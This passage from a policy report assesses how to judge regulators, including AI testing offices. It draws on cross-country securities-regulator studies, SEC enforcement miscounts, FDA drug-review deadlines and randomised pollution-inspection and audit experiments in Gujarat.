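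AISI had the opposite experience. It had early access to Mythos Preview in April, but in September Anthropic declined to give it Mythos 5.1 before release, while giving access to similar American organisations, ITPro reports, citing the Financial Times. This was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. It still had the staff and equipment to run such tests, having tested GPT-6 Astra before release only a week earlier. British officials saw the decision as part of a wider protectionist shift among American companies, but Anthropic's reasons are unknown.

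Where AI companies are based confounds any comparison of the three governments. The companies behind Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in are American, so the US government can order them to restrict a model, and those orders can also cut off other governments' access. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, complains that the EU had to ask a private American lab for permission to examine a threat to its own infrastructure. More money for ENISA would not have changed that. American agencies also faced political obstacles, since the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" while other parts of the government were trying to use its model.

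To separate an office's own speed from these outside causes, an observer would need to know when the office asked for a model, when it got access and when it finished testing. The wait for access depends heavily on the company and on politics, while the time spent testing depends mostly on the office. For Mythos, AISI comes closest to supplying these dates, but its published evaluation omits the date AISI received the model.

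## Securities regulators: do staff and budgets predict results?

Three governments in one year are too small a sample to show how much money and staff matter. Securities regulators, the agencies that police the sale and trading of shares and bonds, allow a much larger comparison. Dozens of countries have one, many publish their budget and headcount, and economists can compare these figures with a result, the size of each country's stock market. In theory, people buy more shares, and pay more for them, where they trust someone to stop company insiders from cheating them.

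### A score for powers on paper

The debate began with a study of law, not resources. La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (2006), in *What Works in Securities Laws?*, asked one lawyer in each of 49 countries about the rules for selling new shares as they stood in December 2000. From the answers, they gave each country's regulator a score between 0 and 1 for its formal powers. The score is the average of five parts:

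- the regulator's independence from the government, and whether it deals only with securities or also supervises banks
- its power to write rules without another authority's approval
- its power to demand documents and testimony
- its power to order companies, their accountants and the banks that sell their shares to stop or correct something
- criminal penalties for leaving important facts out of a prospectus, the document that describes the shares to investors

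The United States and Australia scored 0.90, Japan scored zero, and the average was 0.52.

La Porta and colleagues compared the scores with seven measures of stock market development, allowing for national wealth, the efficiency of the courts and shareholders' rights in company law. Countries with higher scores did better on only two measures, the value of shares held by outside investors and the amount that newly listed companies raised. When the researchers added disclosure rules and the rules for investors' lawsuits to the analysis, the score no longer predicted any of the measures, while disclosure rules predicted all seven. They concluded that public enforcement plays "a modest role at best", and that poor countries were unlikely to build up a stock market by relying on it.

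The evidence was more mixed than that conclusion suggests. In the richer half of the countries, higher scores went with larger markets, but only because of regulators' power to write rules. An earlier draft of the paper (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 2002) reported that public enforcement benefits markets, especially in countries with efficient bureaucracies.

### Staff per million people, budget per billion dollars

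Jackson and Roe (2009) wrote *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* partly because the World Bank had taken up the case against public enforcement. They doubted that a regulator's legal powers show how hard it works, because many regulators that can refer crimes to prosecutors never do. The index of those powers relied on debatable scoring choices, such as marking down regulators that also supervise banks, even though that wider view might help them. Another team's index of formal powers had a slightly negative correlation with this one, although two good measures of the same thing should agree more closely.

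Jackson and Roe measured the number of staff who oversee securities markets per million inhabitants and the regulator's securities budget per billion dollars of GDP, both for 2005.

La Porta and colleagues had also tested staff numbers and found no effect, but they apparently didn't adjust for population. That adjustment makes a large difference. India's regulator had 0.43 staff per million people and Hong Kong's had 59.59, almost 140 times as many. Multiplied by population, those rates give roughly 470 staff in India and 400 in Hong Kong, so an unadjusted headcount would rank India's regulator slightly higher.

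Some countries have a single agency for banks, insurers and securities, which makes it hard to know how many of its staff work on securities. It is hard to know how many of the EU AI Office's 140 staff supervise frontier models for the same reason. Jackson and Roe dealt with combined agencies by building three samples. The smallest includes only regulators with separate securities figures, and covers 30 countries for staff and 26 for budgets. The main sample adds combined agencies that publish enough to separate out the securities work, and covers 38 countries for staff and 34 for budgets. The largest fills the remaining gaps with estimates, and covers 53 and 46.

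| | Formal powers (0 to 1) | Staff per million people | Budget per $1 billion of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.77 | 5.9 | $28,900 |
| Netherlands | 0.47 | 23.5 | $131,300 |
| United Kingdom | 0.68 | 19.0 | $80,900 |
| United States | 0.90 | 23.8 | $83,200 |
| Japan | 0.00 | 4.3 | $15,800 |
| Hong Kong | 0.87 | 59.6 | $320,500 |
| Nigeria | 0.33 | 4.3 | $339,700 |
| Average | 0.52 | 19.7 | $93,500 |

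France's regulator looks tough when judged by its powers but weak when judged by its budget. Its powers score of 0.77 is more than a standard deviation above average, while its budget is about a third of the average. A few financial centres raise the average budget a lot, but France still spent only half as much as the median country. The Netherlands, by contrast, has slightly below-average powers and well above-average resources.

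A country can also rank low on staff and high on budget. Nigeria had few staff relative to its population but the second-largest budget relative to GDP, four times the American figure. Jackson and Roe suspected a misplaced decimal point, corruption or jobs with no duties. Kenya had fewer than one regulator per million people, yet its budget relative to GDP was slightly above that of the United States. In a small economy, even a small agency's budget can be large relative to GDP.

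### Resources against powers

To compare the measures, Jackson and Roe reran the earlier analysis with regressions of this form:

market size = a + b × resources + c × formal powers + d × controls + error

The controls were again wealth, the courts and shareholders' rights. The coefficient b measures how much larger the market is in countries with better-funded regulators when the other factors are equal, and c does the same for regulators' powers. Jackson and Roe counted a coefficient as statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that far from zero less than 10% of the time, which is a fairly lenient threshold.

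They used four measures of market size: the total value of shares relative to GDP, trading volume relative to GDP, the number of domestic listed companies relative to population, and the value of initial public offerings (a company's first sale of shares to the public) relative to GDP. For each measure, they ran one regression with only the powers score, one with only staff, one with only budget, and two that combined the powers score with one of these resource measures.

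| | Appearances | Significant | Significant when both were included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff or budget | 16 | 14 | 7 of 8 |
| Formal powers | 12 | 3 | 1 of 8 |

Resources clearly won. Their only two failures came when Jackson and Roe used budgets to predict the number of listed companies.

The score of 14 out of 16 overstates the evidence because the tests are far from independent. They reuse the same countries, the four market measures overlap, and regulators with many staff tend to have large budgets. The regressions also covered fewer countries than the main sample, 33 for staff and 29 for budgets. Five countries, including Luxembourg, were excluded because they were not among the original 49. Leaving them out probably made the results more reliable, since Luxembourg had 315 staff per million people, more than five times as many as Hong Kong.

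In an analysis that also included disclosure and lawsuit rules, a budget one standard deviation higher was associated with a stock market almost twice the size of the average country's. But one standard deviation is $108,600 per billion dollars of GDP, which is more than the average regulator's entire budget. An increase that large would have raised US spending from $83,200 to $191,800 per billion.

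A few unusual places also account for part of the result. When Jackson and Roe repeated the fuller analysis with extreme values pulled closer to the rest, the share of regressions in which resources were significant fell from 96% to 71%. With a stricter method that gives outliers little or no weight, it fell to 50%. Dropping Nigeria, however, made the results stronger. Overall, resources predicted market size about as well as disclosure rules did, and much better than the rules for investors' lawsuits.

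Staff and budgets were much worse at predicting how well markets worked than at predicting market size. Neither was associated with more stable or more efficient markets, and countries with larger budgets scored slightly lower on efficiency. Larger budgets were also not associated with easier access to the stock market for new and medium-sized firms. The statistical case for inputs therefore depends on market size, which is easy to measure but is only indirect evidence that a securities regulator does its job of keeping trading honest.

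### Why outputs were left out

Jackson and Roe considered using outputs, such as the number of cases, the size of fines and the rate of convictions, but decided against it for three reasons. First, many countries had no such data. Second, a low count could mean that a regulator was so well funded that nobody dared to break its rules. The imaginary office's 16 cases are ambiguous for the same reason. Third, regulators enforce rules in different ways. The United States brings formal cases, while Britain and Japan rely more on private discussion and guidance, so a count of published sanctions would miss much of the work in Britain and Japan. The same problem arises with the EU AI Office, which prefers dialogue.

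As a result, none of the regressions included a count of cases or fines. The study shows that inputs predict market size better than powers on paper do, but it didn't test whether they predict it better than outputs do. Jackson and Roe considered the question open and asked the World Bank and others to collect figures on prosecutions, penalties, convictions and on-site inspections.

They also acknowledged weaknesses in their measures. A large budget may pay for idle staff or jobs for politicians' friends. A small regulator that chooses its cases well and punishes severely can deter more wrongdoing than its headcount suggests. Two regulators with the same money can also spend it differently, as the American and British ones did.

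The legal scholar John Coffee compared spending with penalties in *Law and the Market* (2007). According to Knowledge at Wharton, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) imposed $1.8 billion in penalties in 2005, 60 times as much as its British counterpart. The American economy was only about five times as large as Britain's. Yet the two countries spent almost the same share of GDP on securities regulation, and the United States spent less than Britain relative to the size of its stock market.

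Budgets alone would not have shown this difference. Penalties show how each regulator chose to work, but they are poor evidence of which one worked better. Britain's penalties alone would suggest that it barely regulated its markets, yet Jackson and Roe list it among the countries most successful at attracting new companies to their exchanges.

### Do budgets build markets, or markets budgets?

Large regulators and large markets could be correlated because the markets grew first. One reader of Jackson and Roe's paper compared securities regulators to the offices that register cars, which collect more fees and hire more clerks when more people drive. Hiring those clerks doesn't cause more people to drive.

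Jackson and Roe answered that regulators' budgets generally depend on political decisions, not just on the fees they collect. In 2001, for example, the SEC took in $2.06 billion in fees, but Congress let it spend only $430 million. Politicians can still respond to a large market, because they have good reason to fund a strong regulator in a country where many voters own shares. Jackson and Roe expected causation to run both ways.

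Jackson and Roe found that larger staffs and budgets, the most expensive part of regulation, are associated with larger markets. This also weakened La Porta and colleagues' argument that reverse causation was unlikely. La Porta and colleagues had reasoned that if large markets simply led governments to adopt better regulation, the expensive parts of regulation would be associated with large markets. In their data, cheap legal rules were, but costly features such as an independent regulator were not.

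There is some historical evidence against the simplest form of reverse causation, in which a booming market automatically produces a well-funded regulator. Congress cut the SEC's funding during the stock market boom of the 1990s and raised it after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Jackson and Roe believe this pattern is common around the world. But a pattern within one country over time does not explain why Hong Kong spent so much more than Spain.

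Jackson and Roe used instrumental variables to test whether a regulator's resources affect the stock market. The method requires a factor that affects those resources but has no other connection with the market, so that any effect on the market must come through the regulator. They first used whether a country's law descends from English common law, and found nothing significant. They then used the size of the economy, since large countries need fewer regulators per person. This gave significant results in six of eight tests, but a large economy may also need a larger stock market for other reasons. They called the evidence only suggestive.

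### The SEC's budget over 65 years

Following one regulator through time avoids many of these problems, because the country, its legal tradition and the agency stay the same. *Public Enforcement of Securities Market Rules* (Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann, 2014) does this for the SEC from 1946 to 2010, using budgets and numbers of investigations and enforcement cases from the SEC's annual reports. Its main measure of enforcement is injunctions, which are court orders that require someone to do something or, more often, to stop doing something.

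Their method asks whether past budgets help to forecast this year's injunctions. In simplified form, the equation is

injunctions(t) = c + a₁ × budget(t−1) + a₂ × budget(t−2) + b₁ × injunctions(t−1) + b₂ × injunctions(t−2) + error

Here t is the year, "injunctions" is the change in the number of injunctions from the year before, and "budget" is how far the SEC's inflation-adjusted spending was above or below its long-term trend. If a₁ and a₂ are both zero, past budgets add nothing to a forecast based on past injunctions. If either is not zero, past budgets improve the forecast, and economists say that the budget "Granger-causes" injunctions, although this does not establish causation in the ordinary sense. A second equation tests whether past injunctions help to forecast the budget.

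The SEC's budget helped forecast injunctions. After an unusually large budget increase (one standard deviation), the SEC at first carried out more investigations. Injunctions then fell, by 11% within five years and 14% within ten. When Lohse and colleagues added the cases that the SEC brings before its own judges, the declines were 9% and 13%.

They interpret the decline as a sign that firms noticed the SEC was stronger and broke fewer rules. The order of events supports this, because investigations rose first, which would not have happened if the SEC had wasted its new money. Someone who judged the SEC by injunctions alone would have seen fewer results after a budget increase and might have recommended a cut.

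But the study did not measure misconduct directly, and other explanations also fit the figures. The SEC might have used the money for fewer and more demanding cases, and Lohse and colleagues infer that it investigated more thoroughly. A fraud that makes headlines might also lead Congress to raise the SEC's budget and frighten executives into behaving better for a few years, whatever the SEC does. The budget would then forecast the decline in cases without having caused it, and a forecasting test cannot rule out a common cause of this kind.

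The effect was also modest, with the budget accounting for about 11% of the variation in injunctions over the full period. Up to 1999, past injunctions also helped forecast the budget, which suggests that Congress was sometimes responding to misconduct.

Weber, Xu and Zhang (2026) found evidence that stronger SEC oversight can make managers too cautious, especially when they worry about their careers. A larger budget can therefore affect companies in ways that are partly harmful, but a count of violations would show only the improvement.

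### How far later research settles causation

Jackson and Zhang (2024) reviewed the research that followed in *Does Public Enforcement Work?* and concluded that greater public enforcement is associated with stronger capital markets on most of the usual measures. They acknowledge that comparisons across many countries are poorly suited to establishing causes. But they write in *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective*, a summary of the chapter on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that newer research "has now established that causality runs from enforcement to market outcomes."

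That is probably too strong. The studies they single out in the summary concern the SEC, which is unusually well funded and litigious, so it is unclear how far the results apply elsewhere. They use "enforcement" to mean both the SEC's actions and how it allocates its resources, so an effect of enforcement is not necessarily an effect of the budget. Congress's response to Enron also shows that market events do influence the resources regulators receive. The research makes it likely that enforcement improves markets, but it does not rule out that markets also shape enforcement, as Jackson himself expected in 2009.

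Staff and budget figures also don't measure how willing a regulator is to use its resources. Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer, in *Coase versus the Coasians*, compared Poland and the Czech Republic in the 1990s. Poland had strict enforcement by a "highly motivated regulator" and a fast-growing stock market, while the Czech Republic took a hands-off approach and its market stagnated. By 2005, according to Jackson and Roe's figures, the Czech regulator had 12.9 staff per million people and the Polish one 4.6. The Czechs may have been making up for earlier neglect, so these figures don't contradict the earlier comparison, but judging by them alone would lead to the wrong conclusion about which country had taken enforcement more seriously in the 1990s.

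If these findings carried over to AI, the number of specialists in the EU AI Office would predict its future performance better than the long list of powers in the AI Act. That seems reasonable for an office that already has powers, but it is much less clear for the American and British testing bodies, which depend on developers' consent. In La Porta and colleagues' data, 43 of the 49 securities regulators had at least some power to demand documents or testimony, so the results provide little evidence about authorities that have none.

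## Enforcement counts and deadlines: the US securities and drug regulators

Jackson and Roe left case counts out of their study and asked the World Bank to start collecting them. The SEC, the US securities regulator, has published a count since the 1930s, along with details of the underlying cases, so outsiders can check what the total contains. In *Reporting Agency Performance*, the legal scholar Velikonja (2016) sorted by hand the 9,679 enforcement actions the SEC listed for fiscal years 2000 to 2014. The SEC had reported a record 755 actions in 2014, 26% more than in 2002, but her recount showed that its core enforcement work had hardly grown over that period.

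### One fraud, three enforcement actions

The SEC counted legal proceedings rather than wrongdoers or investigations. In May 2013 it sued an Atlanta lawyer whom it accused of defrauding customers of at least $5.4 million. It then opened a second proceeding to bar him from the securities industry and a third to stop him practising before the SEC as an attorney. All three came from one investigation, but the SEC counted each in that year's total. It counted defendants the same way, so it counted him three times.

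Velikonja calls the later proceedings follow-on actions. The SEC normally has to bring them separately because only its own administrative judges can impose most of these bans. Between 2008 and 2014 it brought follow-on proceedings against 1,575 people and firms, and only nine prevailed, all because the original conviction or injunction had been overturned. The bans keep dishonest brokers away from new customers, but they are poor evidence that the SEC is catching more people.

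The total also depended on how officials divided a case. In 2014 the SEC investigated one man who had set up twenty mining companies, and it recorded twenty enforcement actions, although a single order suspended all twenty share registrations. In another case the SEC filed three actions against an audit firm and two of its partners, while the board that oversees auditors dealt with all three in one action. Splitting a case takes the SEC little extra work when the defendants have already agreed to settle. Velikonja found no evidence that officials split cases to raise the total.

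### What the recount found

Besides follow-on actions, Velikonja excluded two types of case that the SEC had counted. The SEC brings contempt proceedings against people who disobey earlier orders. It brings delinquent filing cases to cancel the share registration of companies that have stopped submitting their accounts. Most of those companies are empty shells that never reply, and the SEC does not have to prove that anyone meant to break the law. The table shows how each type contributed to the rise.

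| | 2002 | 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-on and other duplicate actions | 148 | 248 | +100 |
| Contempt proceedings | 47 | no longer counted | −47 |
| Delinquent filing cases | 10 | 107 | +97 |
| Core enforcement actions | 393 | 400 | +7 |
| Total reported by the SEC | 598 | 755 | +157 |

The core figure ended near where it began but fluctuated in between, dropping to 309 in 2006 and jumping to 420 a year later. The trend also depends on the starting year. From 2000 to 2014, core actions rose by 16%, while the SEC's own total rose by 50%. The recount is slightly too strict for 2014, because 81 of that year's follow-on actions were based on a criminal conviction or another agency's case that the SEC had never counted before, so they were not duplicates in its total.

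The duplicates could make a decline look like an increase. After the 2008 financial crisis, many people wanted to know whether the SEC was getting tougher on Wall Street. Its reported cases against brokers and municipal securities dealers rose from an average of 94 a year in 2000–2009 to 130 in 2010–2014. Without the duplicates, Velikonja's tables show a fall from 49 a year to 35. The SEC also announced a record 61 insider trading cases in 2008, but 17 were follow-on actions, and the remaining 44 were fewer than the 53 it had brought in 2002.

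The errors sometimes made the SEC's enforcement record look weaker than it was. The SEC reported a 45% increase in market manipulation cases in 2008, but the recount puts the increase at 53%. The errors also don't undermine every study that used SEC data. Lohse and colleagues measured enforcement mainly by court injunctions, which mostly avoids the problem because follow-on actions go before the SEC's own judges.

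### Fines ordered and fines collected

The SEC's other headline figure was the money it ordered wrongdoers to pay, including both fines and the return of illegal profits. In 2014 it ordered $4.17 billion and collected about $2.1 billion. Some of the difference was money the SEC had waived because the people who owed it were bankrupt or going to prison. In other cases it let defendants subtract what they owed in a parallel criminal case, so the same money could appear in both the SEC's total and the Justice Department's.

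The SEC described these sums as money it had "secured" or "obtained", and even specialists mistook them for money collected. An article in the *Harvard Law Review* reported the $2.8 billion ordered in 2011 as the amount recovered, but the SEC had collected $1.5 billion.

Collections would measure the money received more accurately, but they would be a worse target. A large bank can pay its fine in full, while someone who has run a pyramid scheme has usually spent the money. If Congress judged the SEC by what it collected, officials would have a reason to pursue solvent firms instead of swindlers.

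### More of the easy cases

The mix of cases also shifted towards offences that do not require proof of intent. The SEC used to bring about ten delinquent filing cases a year, but from 2010 it brought more than 100 a year. Cases under Rule 105, which restricts bets against a company's shares just before a public offering, rose from two in 2012 to 23 in 2013 and 30 in 2014. In September 2014, the SEC filed 36 cases over insiders' failure to report trades in their own companies' shares.

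The cases over Rule 105, insiders' missing reports and the twenty mining companies make up 86 of the 400 core actions, so even the core total includes many that took little work. Core actions rose by 63 between 2013 and 2014, and growth in these three groups probably explains most of that increase.

It is harder to establish whether officials chose these cases to raise the count. The SEC's fiscal year ends in September, and it filed most of its Rule 105 cases in that month, which looks like an effort to improve the annual total. One SEC enforcement lawyer said that counting cases was "built into the soul" of the division. Agencies also had a reason to worry about their figures because, under a 1993 law, the White House budget office may propose that Congress cut or end a programme that misses a performance target three years running.

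But the SEC had policy reasons too. Mary Jo White, who became its chair in 2013, openly favoured punishing small violations, on the theory that this discourages larger ones. Cancelling the registration of shell companies also protects investors, because swindlers use these companies' shares in schemes to push up the price and then sell. Velikonja seems right to conclude only that the statistics probably influence which cases the SEC brings, and to say that her study cannot show how it chooses them.

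### The SEC's changes and the 2019 audit

The SEC soon revised its method, having already dropped contempt proceedings from the total in 2013. About a month after Velikonja circulated a draft in September 2015, the SEC published its annual results with follow-on actions listed separately. In February 2016 it labelled each case in its detailed list as stand-alone or follow-on. She presents the second change as a response to her draft, but SEC staff later told auditors that better software had made the new presentation possible.

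Those auditors worked for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2019) found that the enforcement division had written procedures for entering cases in its database but none for producing its annual report. Staff described an informal process in which the division's two directors chose the statistics, a contractor extracted them from the database, and someone who knew the data checked them. The division could not produce documents showing that staff had followed this process. It said it had not written procedures for the report because the law did not require the report.

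The SEC agreed to fix this. In November 2020 it adopted written procedures and a certification form that records the steps and data sources behind each published figure, according to GAO.

This is a sensible remedy for errors, but it does not address the other problems. GAO did not test whether the SEC's data were accurate or ask whether the SEC was bringing the right cases. A correctly certified total can still consist largely of cases against empty companies. The enforcement division has acknowledged that the nature, quality and effects of its cases may be a better guide than statistics alone.

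### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been judged by how quickly it reviews new drugs. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of these reviews, and in return the FDA has committed to deadlines. By 2008 it aimed to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

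*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (*New England Journal of Medicine*, March 2008), compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline, but the estimate was very imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8).

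The FDA immediately objected that it could not reproduce the numbers and prepared a detailed letter to the journal, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the agency, said the FDA approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, there would be few other drugs to compare them with, and those few might be unusual.

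Carpenter published corrected figures that July. He accepted that the FDA had found mistakes, but said that the agency's records also contained errors and that his conclusions still held. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported that, in the corrected data, 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of later being flagged for severe safety problems. That is about 13 drugs, so moving a few of them to the other group could change the result noticeably.

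The pattern could plausibly arise because reviewers hurried, or because complicated drugs take them right up to the deadline and are also riskier, however long anyone studies them. The study is only suggestive evidence that deadlines made reviews worse. Even if they did, patients also gained from getting effective drugs sooner. No one could weigh these effects from the share of decisions made on time alone, because careful and rushed reviews can both meet the deadline.

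### Three ways a target spoils a measure

Charles Goodhart and Donald Campbell both described the general problem in the 1970s. Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. Campbell, an American psychologist, went further and argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to track.

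The SEC and FDA cases involve three different faults, and each needs a different check.

| Fault | Effect on the figure | Effect on the work | How to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounting | wrong | none, necessarily | publish the full list and let outsiders recount |
| Choosing easy work | correct | hard cases get less attention | sort the cases by difficulty |
| Hurrying | correct | each task gets less care | examine the quality of finished work, sometimes years later |

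Agencies can miscount even without a target. The SEC had reported its cases in much the same way since 1987, six years before Congress passed the law on performance targets, so pressure from Congress cannot have started the double counting, although it may have prolonged it. Agencies can also use the wrong denominator. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives markets, reported that it cooperated with other authorities in 100% of its investigations, but it had left out every investigation that it had not referred to them.

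Goodhart's and Campbell's warnings apply more directly to choosing easy work and hurrying, because in both cases people change what they do. Fixing the count alone may make these faults worse. If an agency can no longer count a case twice but still needs a higher total every year, it has more reason to look for simple cases. Velikonja therefore proposes that Congress stop threatening to cut budgets when enforcement figures fall. She also wants someone outside the agency to define the measures and agencies to release their raw data.

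Counts of AI evaluations are open to all three faults. Anyone who added the British and American totals together would count their joint evaluation of Kimi K3 twice. An office that needed higher numbers could choose quick automated tests, or models that anyone can download, to avoid negotiating for access to closed ones. It could also hurry by setting low token limits or reading fewer records of test runs, particularly if a developer's release date set the deadline. NIST has already promised to publish more reports if its budget grows, and that target could encourage these shortcuts. There is no evidence that the American or British testers have taken any of them to raise a count, and AISI's move to larger token budgets is evidence against it.

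### Budgets and staff can be inflated too

Input figures can also mislead, because a law can authorise money that Congress never provides. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 authorised annual budgets for the SEC that rose from $1.3 billion in 2011 to $2.25 billion in 2015. Congress gave the SEC only $1.5 billion in 2015, so the authorised figure overstated its actual budget by half. The bill for the American AI testing centre would likewise only authorise $20 million a year, and Congress could provide less.

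A headcount can be too high if it includes vacant posts, such as the 38 announced for the EU AI Office, or if it uses a broad label, such as NIST's 93 posts for AI.

Errors in inputs are usually easier to correct than errors in outputs. The White House budget office has standardised how federal agencies report their finances, but agencies largely choose their own performance measures and how to calculate them. An outsider could check the SEC's 2015 budget against a short table on its website, whereas Velikonja had to classify thousands of cases by hand to check the agency's enforcement total.

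## Pollution control in Gujarat: what more inspections changed

Even an accurate count of what a regulator does doesn't show whether doing more of it would help. The records of the SEC and the FDA can't show this either, because a regulator that does more of one thing usually changes other things at the same time. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists and the state's environmental regulator ran two randomised experiments that provide much better evidence. One roughly doubled the number of inspections per factory. The other kept the same audit requirement but changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors.

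The Gujarat Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 plants. It can close a plant or have its water and electricity cut off. In the year before the experiments, about 10% of the plants in the audit study lost a utility connection at least once.

### Twice as many visits

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes the inspection experiment, which covered 960 plants. Half received extra inspections from August 2009. In 2008, plants in both groups had averaged about 1.2 inspections, and the board had visited roughly 40% of the plants less often than its rules prescribed.

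The extra visits were meant to close that gap. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, describes the schedule in its summary *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. Every plant in the treatment group got a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the other three quarters, or about three visits a year on average. A lottery assigned the extra visits, so officials could not choose where they went. The officials who later decided whether to punish a plant did not know whether it was in the treatment group.

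Treated plants received more than twice as many inspections as the others. According to the study's 2014 working paper, the board was also more than twice as likely to cite a treated plant for breaking pollution standards. But it was no more likely to find extreme polluters or to impose costly penalties.

Pollution from the factories hardly changed. The *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports pollution readings that the researchers took themselves at the end of the study. At plants in neither experiment's treatment group, 61.4% of readings met the legal limit. Extra inspections raised that share by 3.7 percentage points, significant only at the 10% level. The share of readings below five times the limit rose by just 0.3 points, so any improvement came from plants that were already close to complying. Average pollution was 0.02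 standard deviations lower, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.09, so the true effect could easily be zero.

Anyone who judged the board by inspections or citations would have seen its performance double.

### Why the extra visits achieved so little

Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on those they expected to be dirtiest. The researchers estimate that under this system half of all plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while the worst might receive ten. The extra inspections were assigned by lottery, without using officials' knowledge of the plants, and found fewer extreme violators than the inspections officials chose.

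Finding extreme violators matters because the board saves its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was above ten times the limit. A visit to a plant slightly over the limit therefore usually led to a letter or a citation, which costs a factory little.

Officials also had information beyond their own measurements. Duflo and colleagues did not share their final pollution readings with the board, then tracked which plants it inspected over the following year. Among plants outside the inspection treatment, those polluting at five or more times the limit received 0.67 more inspections than compliant ones, against an average of 1.4. The comparison controls for each plant's industry and size, its recent penalties and the board's own latest readings. The extra information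 could have come from complaints, earlier visits or talk at neighbouring factories.

The researchers then built a model of how the board picks plants to inspect and how plants respond. In simulations, targeted inspections, where officials chose the plants, cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. As a rough illustration, suppose each targeted visit removes three units of pollution and each random visit removes one. A board that makes 100 targeted visits removes 300 units. If it adds 100 random visits, its inspection count doubles but the pollution it removes rises by only a third, to 400 units. If it instead replaces the targeted visits with 200 random ones, its inspection count still doubles but the pollution it removes falls to 200 units.

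This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly because no group received extra visits chosen by officials. Such visits might also have had disappointing results, since the dirtiest plants were already being inspected so often. The threefold difference comes from a model. The board's information about pollution was still poor, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

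In the simulations, when the board could observe only 15% of the variation in pollution, its best strategy was to concentrate on the few plants that looked worst. When it could observe 60%, it did better to spread its visits around. Low inspection coverage can therefore mean either that a regulator is neglecting many of its plants or that it is making the best of bad information.

Repeat visits can also be worthwhile. In one case in the board's files, officials inspected a plant in September 2008 and ordered it to close the following January. The plant installed new equipment, but officials found this inadequate in two more inspections, and the board ordered the plant closed again in May. The plant then changed its production process, and the board withdrew the order in June after a fourth inspection. In an annual total, these four inspections count the same as single visits to four plants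 that were obeying the law.

Inspections in the United States were followed by larger improvements than in Gujarat. *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions* (Hanna and Oliva, 2010) found that plants cut air emissions by 15% on average after an inspection under the Clean Air Act. The study was not a randomised experiment, so some plants might have cut emissions anyway. Still, the result fits the Gujarat explanation if American inspectors chose their targets well. Hanna and Oliva also point out that air-cleaning equipment can move pollutants into waste water or solids, so a fall in air emissions may overstate the benefit.

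### Auditors who worked for the factories

The board also got information from private auditors. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an audit every year. The plants hired and paid the auditors, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent the results to the board.

The rules for auditors were strict. Each audit team needed four qualified members, had to be recertified every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and risked losing its certificate for a false report. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

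*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a reform on 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors whose readings matched these checks most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

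Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for suspended particulates, a harmful form of air pollution, but independent engineers who rechecked the plants found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the engineers found 19% in that range. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

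The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied. Differences in skill or equipment between firms therefore cannot explain the result.

Pollution at the reformed plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report, discharged cleaner water. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings in the comparison group and shrinks to 0.11 when the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them, because the plants with those readings had records of breaking the limits and their other samples were also very high.

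The usual indicators would have missed all this. In the first year, 70% of plants in the reformed group and 74% of those in the other group submitted audits. In the second year, the figures were 70% and 64%. Neither difference is statistically significant, so a count of audits would show no effect. Reported compliance would have suggested that pollution was getting worse. Under the old system, audits showed 83% of readings within the limit. The reform lowered that share by 15 percentage points because auditors stopped hiding violations, even as the factories became cleaner.

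### How much better was the audit reform?

| | More inspections | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Plants in the experiment | 960 | 473 |
| Number of checks | more than doubled | about the same |
| Readings within the legal limit | +3.7 points (standard error 2.1) | +2.7 points (standard error 2.7) |
| Average pollution, in standard deviations | −0.02 (standard error 0.09) | −0.21 (standard error 0.10) |

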